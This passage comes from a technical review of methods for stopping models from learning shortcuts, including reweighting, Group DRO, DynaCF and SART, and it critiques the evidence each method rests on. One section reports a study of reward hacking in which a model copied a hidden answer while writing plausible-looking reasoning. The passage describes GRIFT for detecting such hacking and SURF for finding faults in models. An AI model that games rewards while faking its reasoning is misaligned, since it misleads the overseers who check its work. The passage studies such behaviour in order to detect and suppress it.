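| All examples, equal weights | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.81 | −0.18 |
| All examples, consistent ones at weight 1/9 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.81 | −0.18 |
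| 800 consistent examples removed | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Reweighting helps at first. With very small training steps, the reweighted classifier initially classifies new conflicting examples correctly. It starts getting them wrong when it gives the right label a probability of about 70% on consistent training examples and 79% on conflicting ones. Each conflicting example has nine times the weight of a consistent one, so the classifier memorises it sooner. The conflicting examples' gradients then shrink, and the consistent examples increase the classifier's weight on the spurious feature.

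Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weighting also fades in neural networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect. For each of 17 weightings, they took the majority vote of nine networks, and these votes agreed on 82% of test images on average. Single networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed on 78%. Majority votes are more stable than single networks, but the 82% agreement still suggests that the weights made little difference.

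When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class. This effect lasted, and giving the smaller class more weight did not correct it.

The effect of weighting can take longer to fade than people usually train. Developers typically fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four epochs, but when BERT was trained to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. These experiments weighted whole classes, so they do not show how quickly the effect of weighting consistent examples fades when a dataset contains a shortcut.

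In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally explain why the effect of weighting fades. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extend the theory to weights that change during training, as long as each settles at a positive value. ERM is empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary training.

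Zhai and colleagues' argument is simplest for a linear model that predicts numbers and has more parameters than training examples. Each training step adds some multiple of each input to the parameters. Example weights change the multiples, but the total change is still a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in this way fits every example, so training ends there whatever the weights. They checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, training with fixed example weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

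They also prove that, on this kind of task, the difference between weighted and ordinary training shrinks to zero as the network gets wider. For classification without regularisation, their proof covers only linear models. The theory assumes very long training, so it does not rule out a benefit from stopping early.

### Making the weights last

One remedy is to stop the model from fitting its training data so closely. An L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared parameters to the loss, keeps the margins from growing without limit. Fitting some examples better then means fitting others worse, and the example weights affect that trade-off.

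According to Zhai and colleagues, the penalty has to be strong enough to worsen the training fit noticeably. On the six digits, all three methods still converged to the same parameters with a weak penalty, but not with one 100 times as strong. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They point out that the effect of a given weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, and that it is unclear how to choose that strength.

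Another remedy changes the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the shape of the usual loss, which is close to e^(−m) when the margin m is large. If one example has nine times the weight of another, its margin must be larger by log 9, or about 2.2, for the two to influence training equally. This difference matters when the margins are around 2, but hardly at all when they are around 100.

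If the loss instead falls as 1/m, an example's pull is proportional to its weight divided by m². The heavier example then needs a margin three times as large as the lighter one's, however large the margins become. Wang and colleagues prove that, with such losses, a linear classifier's final direction depends on the examples' weights.

They tested this on networks trained until they fitted all their data. One task was telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other was recognising blond hair in a 2% sample of CelebA that included only 33 images from the smallest group. On both tasks, weighting gave higher test accuracy with the new loss than with the usual one, by up to 9 percentage points. Stopping training early also helped with both losses. Removing examples until the groups were equal in size, while keeping the usual loss, was also competitive.

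Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, analyse a loss that multiplies the model's output by a different factor for each group. The constraints of the maximum-margin solution become

$$\Delta_g\,y_i\,\theta^{\top}x_i\ge 1$$

where Δ_g is the factor for the group that contains example i. A smaller factor forces the classifier to give that group a larger margin. In the example with private features, a factor of one half for the conflicting examples means they need a margin of 2. New conflicting examples then have a margin of 0.14 and new consistent ones 0.76, so the classifier gets both right without removing anything.

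Behnia and colleagues prove that the worst-group error approaches zero as the number of features grows, provided the factors are proportional to group size. Weights alone can leave a substantial error under the same conditions. The proof requires far more features than examples and a core feature at least as strong as the spurious one. Choosing the factors also requires a group label for every training example.

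### Just train twice and Group DRO

Just train twice avoids the need for group labels in the training set by using a first model's mistakes to find the conflicting examples:

1. Train a first model that is weak enough to rely on the shortcut, for example by stopping early.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on all the data, with a higher weight on the listed examples.
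4. Use group labels in a validation set to choose how long to train the first model and how much weight to add.

In the original two-feature example, a first model trained for one step misclassifies exactly the 100 conflicting examples. Giving them nine times the weight balances them against the rest. But a first model trained for ten steps makes no mistakes, so it identifies no examples to upweight. If the data contains wrong labels, the first model also misclassifies mislabelled examples that contradict the shortcut, and these then get extra weight when the second model is trained.

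Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but it does not need a first model. It adjusts the weight g_k of each group k as training goes on:

1. Measure the current average loss L_k on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(νL_k), where the setting ν controls how fast the weights change, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Divide each group's weight equally among its examples and update the model using the weighted loss.
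4. Repeat with the new model.

The rule for the group weights is

$$g_k^{(t)}\ \propto\ g_k^{(t-1)}\exp\!\big(\nu L_k^{(t-1)}\big)$$

Suppose we switch the two-feature classifier to Group DRO after one ordinary training step, when the loss is 3.14 on the conflicting examples and 0.016 on the consistent ones. If both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and ν is 0.1, the conflicting group's weight rises to 0.58. Each conflicting example then counts about 12 times as much as a consistent one. Once the model fits every group, the losses are close to zero and the weights stop changing. Group DRO can therefore end at the same solution as ordinary training.

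In experiments by Jain and colleagues, Group DRO did better than Just Train Twice on all four datasets, although it had the advantage of group labels for the whole training set.

The same experiments compared reweighting the groups with removing examples until the groups were equal in size. Reweighting was 7 points better on CelebA-Age and 4 points worse on Waterbirds, and the difference was less than a point on the other two datasets. Removal may have done better on Waterbirds because it is by far the smallest of the standard datasets, which makes its conflicting examples easier for a network to memorise, but a single dataset is only weak evidence for this.

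A more recent comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), tested Group DRO with little training data and very strong shortcuts. It left out the just-train-twice method. Its version of Group DRO started from a model that had already learned the shortcut, whereas people usually apply it from the start of training. The study ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool that clusters maps of the image regions the model relied on.

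The automated labels were unreliable when the features were complex or the smallest groups were tiny. The validation sets also had too few conflicting examples for the researchers to choose settings reliably. This is also a problem for Just Train Twice, whose fourth step depends on such a validation set. Counterfactual knowledge distillation improved generalisation most consistently. It adds edited versions of training images that contradict the shortcut. When conflicting examples are very rare, adding such images may work better than reweighting or removal.

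### Weights from harmless edits

Group labels are hard to define for the data that trains reward models. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. The reward model learns from preference pairs, each with a chosen response and a rejected one. The margin m of a pair is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and the loss is the same as in the two-feature example. If people often choose longer or more heavily formatted responses, the reward model can learn to score length and formatting instead of quality.

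Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, lower the weight of pairs where the model seems to be relying on such features. Before training, simple rules make edited copies of each chosen response. They remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition, or replace overconfident phrases with neutral ones. Edits to mathematics and code must keep all the numbers. If K edited copies pass the checks and copy k has margin m_k, the pair's sensitivity and weight are

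$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m-m_k|+\mu f,\qquad w=\max(0.1,\ 1-s)$$

Here f is the share of copies that score below the rejected response, and μ sets the penalty for such reversals. Suppose a pair has a margin of 2.0, and its two edited copies have margins of 1.8 and 1.6. The average change is 0.3, so the pair gets a weight of 0.7. If the copies' margins are 0.9 and 0.7 instead, the average change is 1.2 and the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1.

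Liu and colleagues weighted all examples equally for the first 5% of training steps, then recomputed the weights throughout the rest of training. They trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 as reward models and measured accuracy on three benchmarks. In the hard part of RM-Bench, superficial features are a poor guide to which response is better.

| Benchmark | 4B model, ordinary training | 4B model, DynaCF | 8B model, ordinary training | 8B model, DynaCF |
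|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard part | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 83.2% | 85.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench2 | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

The largest gains came where the shortcut fails, as expected if the method reduces reliance on the shortcut. Some of the other gains are small, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs. They also do not compare their method with assigning the same weights to random pairs.

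When the researchers computed the weights only once, before training, the 4B model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, worse than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned a shortcut, so its response to the edits is a poor guide to which pairs will later teach it one.

They also varied the minimum weight. Raising it from zero to a small positive value improved results, but raising it further made them worse. This suggests that even the most sensitive pairs contained something useful, which a weight of zero would have discarded. Training used each pair only once, so the models had little opportunity to memorise the pairs and cancel the effect of the weights.

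The down-weighted pairs may not have had correct labels. If a chosen response loses its advantage when its formatting is removed, the formatting may have swayed the person who chose it. The experiment is good evidence that reweighting helps, but weaker evidence that correctly labelled pairs caused the harm.

### Weights learned through training

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, do not define in advance what makes an example harmful. They choose the weights that give the lowest loss on a small, carefully labelled target set. The basic procedure is:

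1. Give every example a weight of 1 and train the model.
2. Measure the trained model's loss on the target set.
3. Calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have changed that loss, by differentiating through the training steps.
4. Lower the weights that raised the target loss, raise the ones that reduced it, and set any negative weights to zero.
5. Repeat with the new weights.

To save compute, they usually divide training into 10 or 20 segments and update the example weights after each one. Differentiating through a single training step, as some earlier methods do, worked much worse. Influence functions estimate something similar, but they approximate it from a finished model instead of following the steps that produced the model.

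The main experiment trained a small reward model on 155,577 human preferences from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses. The target set had 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, and the test set had as many again. Learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578, about 15% lower than ordinary training. The researchers compared this with keeping only the pairs that had the best influence scores, repeating them so that every model trained for the same number of steps:

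| Influence method | Test loss, best 90% kept | Test loss, best 10% kept | Share of the best 10% where people chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.619 | 1.023 | 45.3% |
| Influence functions | 0.627 | 1.764 | 57.2% |
| TracIn | 0.643 | 1.739 | 80.6% |

In the full training set, people chose the shorter response in 40.3% of pairs. Removing most of the data by TracIn score therefore created a strong link between being short and being chosen, which a reward model could use as a new shortcut. This may partly explain the high losses, but it is unlikely to explain them fully, because influence functions produced a much weaker link but a slightly higher loss.

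The comparison does not isolate the benefit of weighting examples over removing them, because the method could also remove examples by setting their weights to zero, and it used a more accurate way to identify which ones helped. With a different target set of 3,000 pairs, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones made it worse because the weights overfitted the target set. As with influence scores, the method may not help if the target set contains the same shortcut as the training data.

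The preferences also contained noisy labels, so some of the gain probably came from reducing their effect. Driss and colleagues do prove a result for correctly labelled data, in a regression problem where the answer depends on two features and the learner underestimates the effect of both. The second feature hardly varies in the target data, so errors in estimating its effect do little harm there. Choosing training examples where the two features have the same sign shifts the learner's error onto the second feature.

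If a small target set guides the choice of examples, the error on the target falls to zero as the training set grows. The error stays above a fixed level if the learner instead trains on all the examples, or on a random subset as large as the chosen one, and then fine-tunes on the target set. This advantage disappears if the target data has the same distribution as the training data. The theorem allows only weights of zero or one, so it shows that removing correctly labelled examples can help, but not that intermediate weights are better.

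### When an example is worth keeping

Keeping an example at a low weight makes sense when it helps the model learn the core feature as well as the shortcut, as the consistent examples in the two-feature case do. A clear photograph of a waterbird over water shows what waterbirds look like, even though it also supports the background shortcut.

Statisticians measure how much information is left after weighting by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average just as precisely:

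$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i q_i\big)^2}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

With 900 consistent examples at a weight of 1/9 and 100 conflicting ones at full weight, the effective sample size is 360. Removing 800 consistent examples instead reduces it to 200. Both methods give the two kinds of example equal total weight, but reweighting keeps more information about the core feature. Adding more consistent examples and lowering their weights to match could never raise the effective sample size above 400, because the 100 conflicting examples would still account for half the total weight.

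In MultiNLI, most of the sentence pairs that balancing discards contain no negation word, so they could teach the task without supporting the negation shortcut. This may be why Group DRO, which keeps them, did much better than removal on this dataset.

Removing an example is safer than lowering its weight when the example is consistent but its core feature is very faint, because it teaches little besides the shortcut. Removal is also safer when the model will train until it has memorised every example, because a low weight then gives little lasting protection unless the developer also changes the loss or adds a strong penalty.

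## Can gradients identify shortcut-promoting examples during training?

Cao and colleagues propose a way to identify, during training, the examples that teach a language model shortcuts. They argue that these examples often have correct labels and reduce the training loss efficiently, so neither label checks nor loss-based filters can find them. Their method, shortcut-aware reasoning training (SART), scores each example from its gradient, then lowers the weight of high-scoring examples and changes the direction in which they update the model.

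### Two signals and a score

One signal compares the example with a small validation set on which the shortcut does not work. Let g_s be the gradient of training example s, and g_V the average gradient over the validation set. Their alignment is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$A(s)=\frac{g_s^{\top}g_V}{\lVert g_s\rVert\,\lVert g_V\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the example and the validation set push the model in the same direction, 0 when the two directions are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite.

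The other signal is the share of the gradient that comes from the final answer. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token t has its own loss ℓ_t. The share is

$$R(s)=\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{answer}}\lVert\nabla\ell_t\rVert}{\sum_{t\in\text{answer and reasoning}}\lVert\nabla\ell_t\rVert}$$

Cao and colleagues take a high share as a sign that the model is learning what to answer and little about how to work it out. They combine the two signals into a ShortcutScore S, which sets the example's weight w:

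$$S(s)=\alpha\max(0,\tau_A-A(s))+\beta\max(0,R(s)-\tau_R),\qquad w(s)=e^{-\lambda S(s)}$$

In the main experiments, α and β are 1, τ_A is 0.3, τ_R is 0.5 and λ is 3. An example with an alignment of 0.1 and an answer share of 0.8 has a score of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so its weight is e^(−1.5), or about 0.22.

Ren, Zeng and colleagues had already used a validation gradient in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018). They weighted each example in a batch by the product of its gradient and the validation gradient, and set negative weights to zero. They used gradients because some loss-based methods give more weight to examples with a small loss and others to those with a large one.

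Unlike the plain product, the cosine does not shrink as the model fits an example. After one step in the two-feature example, a consistent example scored only −0.06 on a balanced target, but its cosine is −0.79. Alignment alone would then give these weights:

| Label | Shortcut points to | Alignment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The given label | −0.79 | 0.04 |
| Correct | The other label | 1.00 | 1 |
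| Wrong | The given label | −1.00 | 0.02 |
| Wrong | The other label | 0.79 | 1 |

The 900 consistent examples together now carry about as much weight as 34 examples at full weight, so the 100 conflicting examples can correct the shortcut. Like influence, alignment does not distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones, so we could not tell from an improved model whether the method had suppressed correctly or incorrectly labelled examples.

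A large answer share is less clearly a bad sign. *GRACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects worked solutions partly by how closely the gradient of each reasoning step points in the same direction as the answer's gradient. A small vision-language model trained on the fifth of a mathematical dataset that GRACE ranked highest scored 8.8% higher on average than one trained on all of it, while a model trained on a random fifth scored 1.4% higher. The two ideas are compatible, because GRACE uses the gradients' directions and the answer share uses their sizes. But GRACE favours agreement with the answer, and Cao and colleagues' component tests do not separate the effect of the answer share from that of alignment.

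### The projection step

A lower weight shrinks an example's gradient but leaves its direction unchanged. Cao and colleagues therefore also perform what they call gradient surgery. If an example's alignment is below τ_A, they replace its gradient with

$$g_s'=g_s-\gamma\,\frac{g_s^{\top}g_V}{\lVert g_V\rVert^2}\,g_V$$

Setting γ to 1, the paper's preferred value, removes the whole component along the validation gradient. If the answer share is above τ_R, the method also halves the part of the gradient that comes from answer tokens.

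They take the technique from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), which trains one network on several tasks. If the gradients of two tasks have a negative cosine, a small gradient step for one task hurts the other. In that case, Yu and colleagues apply the formula above with γ = 1 to each task's gradient, using the other task's gradient in place of g_V. If the cosine is zero or positive, they leave both gradients unchanged so that the tasks can still help each other.

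Cao and colleagues use the same formula but project whenever the cosine is below 0.3. When the cosine is between 0 and 0.3, a training example still reduces the validation loss a little, and the projection removes the component of its gradient that does so.

A small change to the two-feature example shows the effect. Let the spurious feature be four times as large as the core feature, and start with both weights at zero. On a balanced validation set, the pushes on the spurious weight cancel out, so the validation gradient concerns only the core weight. The table gives each example's push on the core and spurious weights, leaving out a common factor:

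| Training example | Push | Alignment | After Yu and colleagues' rule | After Cao and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (1, 4) | 0.24 | (1, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Conflicting | (1, −4) | 0.24 | (1, −4) | (0, −4) |

The rule with the higher threshold removes all of the gradient for the core feature and keeps all of the gradient for the shortcut. Nine examples are consistent with the shortcut for every one that conflicts with it, so the first step raises the spurious weight and leaves the core weight at zero.

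The damage is brief in this case because, after the first step, the conflicting half of the validation set dominates the validation gradient. The conflicting training examples then align almost perfectly with that gradient, and the method leaves their gradients intact. In a large network, the gradients of different examples are often nearly orthogonal, so low positive alignments may persist for longer.

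When the alignment is negative, the projection can help a great deal. In the original two-feature example, a consistent example pushes in the direction (1, 3) after one step, and the projection changes this to about (1.8, 0.6). But subtracting a negative multiple of the validation gradient means adding a positive one, so each such update partly trains on the validation set. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) similarly proves that Yu and colleagues' method is equivalent to changing the weights of the task losses at every step.

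Other work on multi-task learning gives little support for deleting a weakly helpful component. Gradient Vaccine also changes gradients with a positive cosine, but it aligns them more closely, according to *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning* (2024). *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) questions whether it is always right to remove even the conflicting component, because Yu and colleagues' method works well only if it handles the tasks in random order.

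Cao and colleagues also describe a way to find the harmful direction automatically. It searches the directions of earlier updates for the small parameter change that most increases the weighted loss, then moves the model at right angles to those directions. They say this avoids tuning thresholds by hand, but their experiments use fixed thresholds and search over γ and the strength of the answer-token reduction.

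### The experiment

Cao and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only 3.2 million parameters. They trained it for 40 epochs on each of three synthetic yes-or-no tasks, each with 2,000 training, 500 validation and 1,000 test examples.

| Task | The right answer is "yes" if | The shortcut answers "yes" if |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a + b ≥ 10 | a ≥ 5 |
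| Financial analysis | margin ≥ 5 and debt < 5 | revenue ≥ 5 |
| Causal reasoning | x ≥ 5 and z < 3 | correlation ≥ 5 |

They describe half of each test set as "clean", meaning that the shortcut gives the right answer, and the other half as "perturbed", meaning that it gives the wrong one. Accuracy on the perturbed half is their measure of robustness. These are the averages over the three tasks:

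| Method | Accuracy, clean half | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| Majority vote over five sampled answers | 69.1% | 23.3% |
| Dropping high-confidence examples | 74.7% | 54.6% |
| Just train twice | 67.9% | 19.0% |
| Focal loss | 68.2% | 18.2% |
| Group DRO | 73.5% | 36.0% |
| IRM | 73.3% | 34.4% |
| V-REx | 72.1% | 34.9% |
| Fishr | 68.1% | 16.7% |
| Learning from Failure | 69.0% | 19.4% |
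| Influence filtering | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| SART | 92.5% | 87.9% |

Focal loss gives more weight to examples on which the model has low confidence, and Learning from Failure gives more weight to those on which a deliberately biased model has high loss. IRM, V-REx and Fishr need data from several environments and are designed to learn a rule that works in all of them.

SART beat the other methods by a very large margin. Cao and colleagues call influence filtering the strongest baseline, though dropping high-confidence examples gave higher robustness than influence filtering did. SART also came first on each task, with robustness of 95.8% on arithmetic, 78.8% on financial analysis and 89.0% on causal reasoning. It took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training.

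The two parts of the method had much less effect on their own. Reweighting gave 75.2% accuracy and 40.1% robustness, and gradient surgery gave 73.5% and 40.5%. Cao and colleagues attribute the much larger combined gain to the way the parts complement each other, since reweighting changes how much an example counts and gradient surgery changes the direction of its gradient.

### The labels in the synthetic tasks

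According to the paper, the training data "follows the shortcut rule for 70% of samples" and the true rule for the rest. This could mean that the shortcut gives the right answer on 70% of the examples, in which case every label could be correct. It could also mean that the shortcut rule produced 70% of the labels, in which case many of them are wrong.

The second reading fits the paper better. The test sets "exclusively follow the true rule", even though the shortcut gives the wrong answer on only half of each set, so "follow" must refer here to the rule that sets the labels.

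The arithmetic results are also evidence for this. If a and b are random digits from 0 to 9, there are 100 possible pairs, and the two rules disagree on 25 of them. Each pair appears about 20 times in the training set. If all the labels were correct, a network with millions of parameters could learn the answer for each pair, and it should do well on the perturbed test examples. With ordinary training, the network got only 3.2% of them right.

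If the shortcut rule determined 70% of the labels, each of the 25 pairs would have about 14 wrong labels and 6 right ones. A model that learned the most common label for each pair would get about 4% of the conflicting pairs right, close to the reported figure.

Group DRO provides another check. If its two groups are the examples labelled by each rule, the groups give opposite labels to every conflicting pair. Equalising their losses keeps the model from fitting one group's labels better than the other's, so it should get about half of these pairs right. Its reported robustness on arithmetic was close to this, at 48.0%.

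On this reading, about 17.5% of the arithmetic labels (70% × 25%) are wrong under the true rule, or 350 of the 2,000. In the other two tasks, if the features are independent random digits, the rules disagree half the time, so about 35% of the labels are wrong.

The same assumptions suggest that the "clean" test examples are an ordinary random sample, and not only examples where the shortcut works. A model that follows a shortcut should be almost perfect where the shortcut is right, yet ordinary training reached only 62% to 78%. The last column below shows the expected accuracy on a random sample if the model is always right where the rules agree and matches its reported robustness where they disagree:

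| Task | Share of inputs where the rules disagree | Labels wrong by the true rule | Reported "clean" accuracy | Expected on a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 25% | 17.5% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
| Financial analysis | 50% | 35% | 66.4% | 64.3% |
| Causal reasoning | 50% | 35% | 62.4% | 63.2% |

All of this is an inference from the paper's description and results, and the code that generated the data would settle it. If the inference is right, the experiment mainly concerns wrong labels that agree with a shortcut. A filter that drops high-loss examples would miss these labels, as it does in the two-feature example. That is a failure of loss-based filters, but it does not show that correctly labelled examples did the harm.

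### What the detection scores say

Cao and colleagues' own results also weaken the claim that loss cannot reveal shortcut examples. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are shortcut examples with the share of shortcut examples that were flagged. SART scored 0.64, while a loss-based filter that drops examples on which the model's confidence exceeds 90% scored 0.69.

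Neither figure is high. If the shortcut examples are the 70% that follow the shortcut rule, flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.82. A perfect F1 is also impossible when the shortcut rule sets the labels. Where the two rules agree, an example has the same input and label whichever rule produced it, so no score could distinguish the two cases. The best possible F1 on arithmetic is about 0.86.

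Reweighting alone had a detection F1 of 0.85 and gradient surgery alone 0.82. The full method scored much lower but produced far more accurate models, so better detection cannot explain its advantage. Cao and colleagues attribute the advantage to the correction of gradients.

The reported alignments make that explanation hard to follow. The average alignment was −0.08 in ordinary training, −0.14 with surgery alone and −0.03 with the full method, and examples that did not follow the shortcut clustered near zero. With a threshold of 0.3, the method would therefore penalise nearly all examples, including the useful ones, and project their gradients. If it fully projected every gradient in a batch, their sum would be at right angles to the validation gradient, and a small ordinary gradient step would barely change the validation loss.

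Some progress would still be possible because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales the step for each parameter separately, which changes the direction of the overall step, and because the method recomputes the validation gradient only every five steps. But the projection as described does not account for a rise in robustness from 40% to 88%.

The answer share may have had no effect. The paper presents the tasks as yes-or-no classification and describes no written reasoning. If the output is only the answer, the answer share is 1 for every example, so it reduces all the weights equally. AdamW is nearly unaffected when all gradients shrink by the same factor.

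### Two different results for the same settings

Cao and colleagues chose their settings by trying 80 combinations of λ, γ and the answer-token reduction. In the table for that search, the chosen combination has an accuracy of 87.6% and a robustness of 74.2%. In the main results, the same settings give 92.5% and 87.9%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The gap may be more serious than a single inconsistent entry. Several rows for different settings contain identical results, which would make sense if each row gives the best result found with one setting held fixed. In that case, the main result is better than all 80 combinations in the search that produced its settings. Different data or random seeds could explain this, but the main tables give single figures without showing how much they vary between runs.

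The search ranked combinations by a weighted sum of accuracy and robustness, both of which the paper defines on the test set, so the final results are probably too favourable.

### The validation set

Like influence estimates, SART needs validation examples that penalise the shortcut. If every validation example in the original two-feature case were consistent, the conflicting training examples would have an alignment of −0.8 and a weight of 0.04, while the consistent ones would keep their full weight. Ren and colleagues argue that a small unbiased validation set is necessary to correct biases in general, because the problem is not well defined without one.

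Anyone who has a correctly labelled validation set can also train on it. In the arithmetic task, 500 random validation examples would cover about 99% of the 100 pairs, so a model that memorised them would get almost every test example right without using the training set. SART uses the gradients of the validation examples throughout training, but none of the listed baselines trains on those examples. Ren and colleagues assume that the training set already includes the validation examples, and recommend adding them if it does not.

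Other methods try to avoid using a validation set. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (Ahn, Kim and Yun, 2022) uses the same two stages as just train twice, but samples each example more often for the second model the larger its gradient was in the first. It explicitly assumes that no labels are wrong. When 1% of training examples conflicted with the shortcut, accuracy on unbiased test images rose from 25.9% to 42.0% on CIFAR-10 images with added corruptions, and from 79.1% to 98.4% on coloured digits. But gradient size usually rises with the loss, so these results do not show that gradients provide information that losses don't.

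*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses a signal that remains after the two kinds of example reach similar losses. A fully trained model has memorised the conflicting examples individually, so a small disturbance to the inputs changes its predictions on them far more often than on the others. Rebalancing the training data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. The signal may also pick out some of the dataset's mislabelled birds.

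### Evidence from correct answers

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) comes closer to testing gradients on correct labels. It describes an experiment that added a red square to training images of sheep. The model learned to use the square to tell sheep from cows, and often mistook sheep without it for cows. The most influential training images, measured by cosine similarity of gradients, were correctly labelled sheep with the square. But if every training sheep had the square, the result cannot show that gradients distinguish harmful sheep images from harmless ones.

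Larger language models provide stronger evidence. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. The model learned to copy the answer while writing plausible reasoning. To find out which correct responses depended on this hint, the researchers replaced it with a wrong answer and checked whether the model still solved the problem.

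Their detection method, GRIFT, works without a clean validation set:

1. Compute the gradient of each written response in five layers of the model, using a small set of added parameters.
2. Compress each gradient to a short list of numbers and scale it to a standard length.
3. Divide the responses into two clusters.
4. Inspect 16 typical responses from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the shortcuts. In the experiments, strong language models stood in for a human inspector.

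On coding and logic problems, GRIFT's F1 was around 80%, compared with about 60% for the better of two existing methods. Length and gradient size did not clearly separate genuine solutions from shortcuts, which suggests that the gradient's direction helped distinguish them. Detection got worse once more than 90% of responses used the shortcut, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

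The researchers then took a partly trained model, collected its responses with correct final answers, and fine-tuned it on those that GRIFT judged genuine. They counted a test answer as correct only if it did not depend on the hint:

| Training | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random correct responses | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Correct responses selected by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |
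| Training without hints from the start | 48.4% | 36.5% |

Every response in the fine-tuning sets had a correct final answer, so checking answers could not have improved the selection. This makes the result much better evidence for the general idea than the synthetic tasks. However, a response with a correct answer can still contain wrong reasoning, and the model trains on the reasoning too.

### A clean replication

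A fair test of SART would have to separate correctly labelled shortcut examples from wrong labels, and the benefit of the score from the benefit of having clean validation data. It could work as follows:

1. Use the true rule to label every example, and create the shortcut by choosing which inputs to include. With three-digit numbers there are a million pairs, too many to memorise from a few thousand examples. The rules "a + b ≥ 1,000" and "a ≥ 500" still disagree on a quarter of them, so the researchers could include only a few of those in training. No test pair should appear in the training set.
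2. Make a second version in which the shortcut rule sets some of the labels, to measure how the same methods respond to wrong ones.
3. Give the baselines the validation examples too. One model should train only on those examples, another on the combined data, and a third with Ren and colleagues' weights.
4. Run SART without projection, with projection only at negative alignments, and with the threshold of 0.3.
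5. Vary how many validation examples agree with the shortcut, up to the share in the training set.
6. Include written reasoning in some tasks, so that the answer share can differ between examples.
7. Choose all settings on separate data and report the spread over several runs, as Ahn and colleagues did with three.

In the first version of the task, SART would have to beat the models that train on the validation examples to support the claim about correctly labelled examples. If it beat them only in the second version, it would be a useful detector of systematic labelling errors, but the claim would remain unproven.

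## Can correct examples mislead a language model during post-training?

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce selected responses to a set of prompts. Many then train it on preference pairs, like those DynaCF reweights, and on rewards for responses it writes itself.

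"Correctly labelled" is harder to define here than in image classification. In SFT, the label is the whole response, including any reasoning, but people who review such data often check only whether the response is acceptable or its final answer is right. When a model learns mathematics or programming from rewards, a program usually checks the answer and ignores the reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that it is often hard to demonstrate the right path to an answer but easy to check the answer itself.

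An example can pass a correctness check and still mislead the model. Its reasoning may be bad. Even if the whole response is good, it and similar examples may together suggest a wrong rule about when to respond that way.

### Patterns that developers did not intend

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn to tie a behaviour to incidental features of the prompts used to teach it. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Haiku also rejected the sum in all 20 attempts when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but in none of 20 when "true" replaced "correct" in the question.

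They built a tool called SURF to search for such faults:

1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes, such as "is in Russian" or "restricts the format of the answer".
2. The model under test responds to them.
3. Another model scores each response from 0 to 100 for a chosen fault, such as contradicting a user who is right.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts. It weights each attribute by the total score of the kept prompts that contain it.
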